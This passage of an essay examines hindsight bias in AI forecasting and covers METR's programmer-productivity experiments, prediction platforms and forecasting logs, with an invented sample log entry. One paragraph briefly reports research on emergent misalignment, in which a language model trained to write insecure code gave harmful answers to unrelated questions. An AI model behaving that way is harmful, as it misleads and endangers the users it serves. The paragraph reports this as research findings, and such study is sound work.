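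Forecast accuracy also depends on who takes part. Open Philanthropy (2023) compared two sets of AI questions on Metaculus. A mixture of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts answered the first set in late 2019 and early 2020, and averaged a log score of 1.77 on questions with numerical answers, where higher is better. The second set came from a later, more open tournament with prize money, where the average was 0.70. The questions differed, so the gap doesn't measure expertise alone. But if a less expert group follows a more expert one, forecasts can get worse even though nobody has forgotten anything.

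The same analysis weakens the idea that forecasters were holding on to a general belief in slow AI progress, which would have led them to underestimate every measure. Of the later tournament's 111 questions, 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores, but they had overestimated computing power and the number of research papers, and perhaps economic measures such as the market value of technology companies. Across all the questions, their forecasts showed no overall tendency to be too high or too low.

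Some of those other measures had little to do with AI, such as one on the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Hindsight bias should also make forecasters' ranges too narrow rather than push their errors in a particular direction, because it would protect an optimistic view as readily as a pessimistic one. There is a hint of such narrowness in the results. When the forecasts were too high, the result landed below the 10th percentile of the forecast more often than between the 10th percentile and the median. For a well-calibrated forecaster, only a fifth of such results should be that low. But people can give narrow ranges for many reasons, and a statistical test of all 69 questions found no clear departure from what an unbiased forecaster would produce.

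Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which examines why people overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified, also contains direct evidence that some forecasters had changed their model of progress. Some had argued that benchmark scores usually rise quickly once they start to climb, and that reasoning models were especially suited to coding. They had learned from earlier surprises and applied the lesson to SWE-bench Verified, where scores then rose more slowly than they expected.

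Finally, people can admit that they were wrong and still change very little. When Tetlock went back to his political experts, most of those whose predictions had failed said that they had been "almost" right and that their understanding was basically sound, according to *Experts Reluctant to Admit They Were Wrong*. This defense differs from hindsight bias because the expert remembers the forecast but denies that the error reveals a problem with their understanding. Similarly, someone could admit that an AI's mathematics result astonished them and then argue that mathematics is a special case. Sometimes that will be correct, since high benchmark scores need not mean that AI is about to transform the economy.

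Yudkowsky thinks incentives also played a part. He complains that when Open Philanthropy held a contest for essays that might change its views, it gave all the prize money to critics who argued for later dates and lower risks. If forecasters expect rewards for sounding moderate, they may hold back a revision they think is right.

### A test of what forecasters remember

No published study appears to have asked people who forecast AI developments to recall their registered forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute has reported how accurate participants in its 2022 tournament were and how much members of its later panel changed their minds, but not what either group remembered predicting. In politics, Tetlock has asked experts to recall their forecasts about the Soviet Union.

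The institute could run such a test on its panel. Without warning, it would ask members how much a result had surprised them and then what they had predicted, with a small payment for getting close. It would include some questions that had not yet resolved, since errors on those would measure ordinary forgetting. For each resolved question, it could then calculate

share of error lost = (recalled forecast − original forecast) / (outcome − original forecast)

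If a panelist predicted 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro, saw a score of 33% and then recalled having predicted 20%, they would remember their error as about a third smaller than it was.

With the 264 panel members who rated AI's importance both times, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift in memory of about 0.17 standard deviations, which is smaller than most effects found in the laboratory. They would have the same chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.17 between how much of their error people forgot and how little they revised. To show that forgetting caused the small revisions, researchers would also have to remind a random half of the panel of their old forecasts before asking for new ones.

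Some panelists might look up their old answers, so the researchers would need to ask about that and analyze those people separately. Panelists also know someone will score them, so they may remember their answers better than most people with opinions about AI. The participants in the 2022 tournament would be a harder test, because they have had four years to forget their answers and read many explanations of why AI improved so fast.

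If panelists recalled their forecasts accurately, hindsight bias in memory could not explain why they kept underestimating AI, and faster progress, sudden jumps or plain caution would become more likely explanations. If they remembered their misses as smaller than they were, and those who misremembered most also revised least, Fischhoff's argument would have its first direct support from AI forecasting. If those who misremembered revised as much as everyone else, that would fit the view that the bias is a harmless by-product of learning.

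## Practices that preserve a record of surprise

Forecasters can start writing down what they expect without waiting for a study of their memory. A written forecast stops them from misremembering the number, at least if they look it up, but it doesn't make them notice an error, measure the outcome properly or forecast better next time. Other practices help with some of those problems, but researchers have mostly tested whether these practices make people feel more surprised or remember more, and rarely whether they improve calibration.

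### Predicting before looking

The easiest practice is to make an estimate before looking up the answer. In the study of American traffic deaths that Munnich and Ranney describe, people who estimated the 2010 rate first were more surprised by how far it had fallen than people who simply read the figure. Those who estimated had also explained their estimates, most often by citing more drunk driving and more phone use at the wheel. Someone who has just written that phone use is causing more deaths will find it hard to believe soon afterward that they expected a fall.

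Because the same people gave both estimates and reasons, the study cannot show which of the two preserved their surprise. The typical difference was also only one point on a five-point scale.

Brod reviews experiments that come closer to isolating the act of predicting. He and his colleagues compared predicting with "postdicting", in which people see the answer and then state what they would have predicted, much as a hindsight group does. In a geography task, people's pupils widened when an answer contradicted their prediction, a sign of surprise and attention. When people postdicted, their pupils reacted no differently to expected and unexpected answers. People whose pupils widened more after a wrong prediction also tended to correct it in a later test. In a second experiment, people who had wrongly predicted the results of soccer matches remembered those results better than people who postdicted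 them.

In a follow-up study, people either predicted an answer or thought of an example of the fact in question, and only predicting made their pupils widen. To be surprised, people seem to need a definite expectation that the answer can contradict, rather than just having thought about the subject beforehand.

Brod also distinguishes a prediction, in which a person has at least some confidence, from a guess about something unfamiliar. He cites a study in which people who guessed first were no more surprised by the answers than people who only studied them. A forecaster who enters 50% only because the form requires a number will probably learn little from doing so. But if 50% is the forecaster's actual estimate, it would be foolish to enter 90% to make the surprise bigger.

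Surprise may help people remember what they learned. Munnich and Ranney describe a study by Clark and Ranney in which people estimated a statistic, saw the true value and rated their surprise. A day later, those who had been more surprised were more likely to remember learning the figure, and remembered the figure itself better.

All of these experiments concern simple facts, which people learned moments after predicting them. Better memory for a soccer score shows that people learned the answer. Forecasters often wait months or years for an outcome and may forget what they expected, so they need to record the number they predicted as well as make the prediction.

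### Considering other outcomes

Another practice is to give reasons why things could have gone differently. In 1988 Hal Arkes and three colleagues gave neuropsychologists a patient's case history and three possible diagnoses. One group estimated how likely each diagnosis was. Three other groups were each told that a different diagnosis was correct, then estimated how likely they would have thought each one without being told. According to Munnich and Ranney, these groups gave the diagnosis they had been told was correct a higher probability than the first group did.

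Arkes and his colleagues then repeated the exercise with new groups, who had to give one reason for each of the three diagnoses. This reduced the bias considerably, but in two of the three conditions the hindsight groups still favored the diagnosis that the researchers had called correct.

Roese and Vohs call this strategy "consider-the-opposite" and say that it has worked consistently, in fields from accounting to political analysis. They argue that people can see how one cause might lead to several results when they look ahead, but tend to settle on the first explanation that fits once they know the result. Giving a reason for a different result makes them start looking for explanations again. Roese and Vohs advise stopping at two or three alternatives, since trying to list many can increase the bias.

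People can do this before or after they learn the outcome. Munnich and Ranney think it works better before, because the neuropsychologists who gave reasons afterwards still did not fully return to the foresight group's judgment. That is plausible, but the experiment did not compare the two timings. Doing it early also has a practical benefit, because a forecaster who writes down in January why a benchmark score might stall will still have that reason on file in December, when people are explaining why the score was bound to rise.

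The experiment measured how the neuropsychologists judged a past case, not how they diagnosed new ones. A clinician could learn to judge colleagues' missed diagnoses more fairly without becoming less confident in their own diagnoses.

### Asking what people expect before publishing a result

Slovic and Fischhoff found in 1977 that people who know the result of a study tend to think it was likely. A researcher who wants to know whether a finding is surprising therefore has to collect predictions before anyone has seen it. In 2019 the economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt argued in *Predict science to improve science* that researchers should do this routinely, and they built a website for collecting the predictions.

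Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* describes how these platforms work. Researchers post a 5-to-15-minute survey in which other people, mostly professors and graduate students, predict what a study will find. The researchers can wait to read the predictions until the results come in, or they can read them before running the study and take more care to measure whatever the forecasters are most uncertain about. By mid-2026 the Social Science Prediction Platform listed 150 studies and 76,313 predictions.

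A record of earlier forecasts makes it harder to dismiss a result as obvious. It can also make a null result more informative. If most forecasters expected a job-training program to have a large effect, finding no effect should change their minds, whereas there is little to learn if everyone expected none.

*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyzes the first 100 projects on the platform, 66 of which had results. On average, forecasters overestimated the effects of the programs and treatments, but they were fairly good at predicting which effects would be larger. More confident forecasters were less accurate, and specialists in the relevant field did no better than other people.

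In the analysis, a panel of motivated repeat forecasters was more accurate than average, but repeat forecasters in general were not. This suggests that making many predictions is not enough to improve someone's judgment. The panel's success could reflect effort or ability, since people who join a forecasting panel may already be unusually good forecasters.

AI researchers have tried something similar on a smaller scale. In 2025 Owain Evans and his colleagues reported that a language model they had trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. Evans told 80,000 Hours that they had done "a little survey" to see whether people could predict the result, without revealing that they already had a surprising finding. People did not expect it.

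It was sensible to hide the fact that there was a finding, because anyone who knows that researchers have found something strange will guess strange things, and may then seem to have predicted it. A small survey can't show how many AI researchers would have been surprised, but it is better evidence than asking them after they have read the paper. Evans also knew of no earlier theoretical argument that predicted this kind of result.

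### Programmers who thought AI had sped them up

All these practices assume that people will eventually learn the outcome, but an experiment by METR shows that people can live through an outcome without noticing it. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 programmers worked on 246 real tasks in projects where they had an average of five years' experience. For each task, they predicted how long it would take with and without AI, and METR then decided at random whether they could use it.

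The programmers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. When the study ended, they still estimated that AI had reduced their time by 20%, so their estimate had moved only 4 of the 43 percentage points between their forecast and the measured result.

The programmers had not noticed that they were slower. This was not hindsight bias, because they gave their final estimates before anyone told them the result. The slowdown would have been hard to notice, because each programmer did a given task only once and could not compare its time with and without AI. They were otherwise quite good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with a correlation between predicted and actual times of 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they could not. A programmer who kept a log of these predictions might have found no single error worth investigating.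 METR found the slowdown only by comparing the tasks where AI was allowed with those where it was not.

METR also asked 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning to predict the result, after giving them details of the experiment, the projects and the programmers' experience with AI. The economics experts expected AI to reduce the time by 39%, and the machine learning experts expected 38%. METR offered most of them up to $50 for an accurate answer and about a third of them up to $100. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the payment formula was imperfect. Pay could not fall below zero, so the answer that paid a forecaster best was not always the one they believed. Because these forecasts were recorded, nobody can credibly claim that experts knew all along that AI would slow experienced programmers down.

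METR was wary of generalizing from the slowdown. In a post on how it communicates its research, METR (2025) wrote that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a more robust conclusion than the claim that AI slows programmers down.

In February, METR (2026) described a second experiment that supported this caution. It began in August 2025, with newer AI tools and 57 programmers. For the ten who had also been in the first experiment, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

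METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. More programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also reduced the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. METR thinks that AI probably helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year before, but that the experiment is only very weak evidence of how much more.

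The conclusion from the first experiment that AI slows programmers down soon went out of date, but the other lesson, that people misjudge how much AI helps them, may last longer. In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers, who typically said that AI had tripled their speed and made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

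METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR tentatively suggests that its staff knew how wrong the programmers in the first experiment had been and adjusted their answers. If so, they had learned something about calibration from other people's recorded errors. But METR says its staff may have adjusted too far, or may do work that AI helps with less.

### A sample entry

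METR's two experiments can also show what a useful log entry looks like. The forecaster below is invented, but the outcome is real.

| Part of the entry | What the forecaster writes |
|---|---|
| Question, March 2025 | Will programmers in METR's experiment take less time, on average, when they can use AI? |
| Rule for deciding | METR's central estimate of the change in time. Any reduction counts as "yes". |
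| Forecast | 90% "yes". Best guess: 35% less time. An 80% chance that the result lies between no change and 55% less. |
| Reasons | Earlier experiments on coding tasks found large savings. Programmers can ignore the AI when it doesn't help. |
| Reasons it could go the other way | These programmers know their projects better than the AI does. Checking its code takes time. |
| What would be surprising | Any slowdown |
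| Outcome, July 2025 | 19% more time |
| Surprise, rated at once | 85 out of 100 |
| Forecast as recalled a month later, before checking | 75% "yes" |
| Revision | AI helps experts less on large projects they know well. Check how often other 90% forecasts have failed. Give the next forecast of this kind 65%. |

The forecast has a Brier score of (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81, and the outcome had a surprisal of 3.3 bits. The forecaster could calculate both figures years later, but the feeling of surprise fades, so they need to rate it on the day they learn the outcome. Foster and Keane found that explaining an outcome makes it less surprising. Becker and colleagues discuss 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, and a forecaster should rate the surprise before reading them.

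Roese and Vohs suggest that the best time to judge what went wrong may be within a few hours of the event, once strong emotions have cooled. They report that hindsight bias grows with time, which favors judging soon, but strong emotions can also distort judgment.

Writing out the reasons provides something to check later and may also help memory. Roese and Vohs cite research from 1988 suggesting that people recall their original answers better, and show less hindsight bias, if they thought more thoroughly about the question and their answer at the time. The reasons against the forecast serve the same purpose as the neuropsychologists' reasons for each diagnosis, and two reasons against it are enough.

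Recording the recalled forecast is optional and takes a few seconds. This forecaster gave "yes" a 90% chance but remembers giving it 75%, so a 90-point error looks like a 75-point one. After a few dozen entries, forecasters would have a rough measure of their own hindsight bias. They would also need to test their recall on some questions that are still open, to allow for ordinary forgetting.

The revision separates what the forecaster learned about AI from what they learned about their own judgment. The lesson about their judgment should be modest, because one failed forecast at 90% does not prove overconfidence. The drop to 65% for the next question mostly reflects the new evidence about programmers.

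Suppose the next question is whether the returning programmers will save time in METR's second experiment. Under the same rule, the answer is "yes", because the central estimate was 18% less time, and the 65% forecast gets a good Brier score of 0.12. If the rule had required a confidence interval that excluded zero, the answer would be "no" and the score would be 0.42. A forecaster who chose the rule after seeing the result could have picked either version, and would probably have felt that it was the intended one all along.

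Forecasters who change their minds before the outcome should add a new dated entry instead of overwriting the old one. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment by Fessel, Epstude and Roese in which people followed a sequence of events and repeatedly estimated how likely a particular ending was. When they later tried to reproduce those estimates, they remembered how their confidence had risen but placed each rise too early. The sequence lasted less than a minute, so people may not make this error over several years. If they do, someone who became convinced in 2023 that AI would advance quickly could sincerely remember being convinced in 2022.

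### Scoring forecasts in public

A forecaster can easily abandon a private log after a bad year, but abandoning a public one is more embarrassing. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them in the following edition. Of the 69 graded predictions it made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partly correct predictions.

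The State of AI Report grades its own predictions but publishes a reason for every verdict, so readers can disagree, sometimes with cause. Its *AI predictions for 2027* lists a 2021 prediction that small image-recognition models would match the accuracy of the best model with a tenth of its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The report counted this as correct because of a model with about a fifth as many parameters, which scored 89.5% when the best scored 90.9%. The report's policy is never to edit a prediction after publishing it, but according to the list, the 2024 edition broadened one about a large AI company acquiring a chip company, so that building one would count too.

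The forecasters say their wrong predictions were mostly right about the direction and wrong about the date. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. It didn't, but by 2022 chips were at the center of American export controls. Tetlock's experts similarly defended their failed forecasts as almost right, but these forecasters still count the prediction as wrong and agree that they should.

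A public record also lets forecasters look for subjects they predict badly. For predictions made up to 2024, the authors scored 75% on what AI companies would do and 38% each on geopolitics and investment, counting partly correct predictions as half right. But they made just four predictions on each of the last two subjects, so chance could explain much of the gap.

Eight years of grading have not obviously made the authors more accurate. With half credit, they scored 58% on predictions made from 2018 to 2021 and 56% on those from 2022 to 2025. They may have chosen harder questions over time, and they say they prefer to predict unusual events.

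The record can't settle this because the predictions have no probabilities. If the authors thought each of the 69 had an even chance, they should have expected about 35 to come true, close to the 33 that did. If they thought each had an 80% chance, they should have expected 55 and were badly overconfident. The AI Digest survey and Cotra's lists of tasks avoided this problem by including numbers.

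A quiz can collect numerical forecasts and give faster feedback. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini published one in which readers estimate the chance that the language model GPT-4 can complete each of a series of tasks, then find out whether it did. Someone can make more of these forecasts in an afternoon than the State of AI Report makes in a year. But the quiz covers what an existing model can do, so a good score doesn't show that a person can predict how fast models will improve.

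### What a log can miss

Keeping a record does little good if nobody rereads it. The store managers studied by Huffman and colleagues saw their rankings every quarter, yet many later remembered a better rank than they had achieved. Seeing a result once evidently did not prevent them from misremembering it, so forecasters probably need to check their old entries whenever they make a new forecast on the same subject.

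Keeping a log can also lead people to favor questions that are easy to score, such as a benchmark result, over harder ones, such as whether AI has become useful. In METR's survey, people gave quite different answers about speed and value. METR thinks one reason is that people use AI for extra tasks that matter less. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of some data that would have taken much longer by hand but isn't important to the project. Someone who logged only the hours saved could become well calibrated about speed and still be wrong about how much AI was helping.

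Broader questions, by contrast, are hard to score. In 2018 the State of AI Report predicted that deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, would "continue to dominate the discussion". A year later the report graded this partly correct and said it wasn't clear how to evaluate it. One of its open predictions for 2027 is just "AGI 2027", meaning artificial general intelligence, a term with no agreed definition. A better approach is to split a vague question into several that can be scored, and to note which parts of it they leave out.

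Sometimes the outcome used to check a forecast is only an opinion. METR's survey respondents typically predicted that by March 2027 AI would make their work 2.5 times as valuable as it would be without AI. METR hopes to ask the same people again, which would show whether their expectations matched their later impressions. The programmers in the first experiment would have roughly matched on this comparison, since they expected to save 24% of their time and later believed they had saved 20%.

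Most people also make too few forecasts to learn much about their calibration. Suppose someone makes 20 unrelated forecasts at 90%, but each event has only an 80% chance of happening. If they suspect overconfidence after five or more failures, which a well-calibrated forecaster would have about 4% of the time, they will detect the problem only 37% of the time. With 100 forecasts and a threshold of 16 failures, the chance of detection rises to 87% with about the same false-alarm rate, but someone who makes ten forecasts a year would need a decade to make that many.

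In the meantime, a few lucky successes can make a forecaster overconfident. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment by Bradfield and Wells in which people watched a video about a couple and predicted which of the two had been unfaithful. Those who were told they were right were more likely to say that they had paid close attention and that the evidence had supported their choice. They also rated themselves as better judges of people in general, although a random guess had a 50% chance of being right. A forecaster who logs only a handful of predictions, or mostly remembers the successful ones, could end up more overconfident than someone who keeps no log.

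Indirect evidence suggests that regular scoring helps. Roese and Vohs note that weather forecasters and chess players get clear, frequent feedback and can adjust their judgments, while stockbrokers and political experts get sparser, more ambiguous feedback. Experience without clear, frequent feedback seems to offer little protection. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham linked expertise to smaller hindsight bias, but a larger 2004 review by Guilbault and colleagues found no relation. These comparisons are suggestive at best, since weather may be easier to predict than politics.

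A horse racing experiment by Petrocelli and Sherman, which Roese and Vohs also describe, provides more direct evidence. The researchers encouraged hindsight bias in some participants, who then became more confident about similar bets and more willing to make them. This suggests that a practice that reduces the bias could also reduce confidence. Whether that improves calibration depends on how confident people were to begin with, since lower confidence would worsen the calibration of someone who was already too cautious.

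None of the experiments described here randomly assigned people to keep a forecasting log and then measured their calibration on new questions. There is separate evidence that the practices in this section increase surprise, improve memory of answers or reduce hindsight bias, but it is an assumption that combining them leads to better forecasts. Trying them takes most people a few minutes per forecast. It is harder for people who care mainly about distant events, because a forecast for 2040 provides no feedback until 2040. They have to practice on shorter-term questions and hope that what they learn about their judgment carries over.
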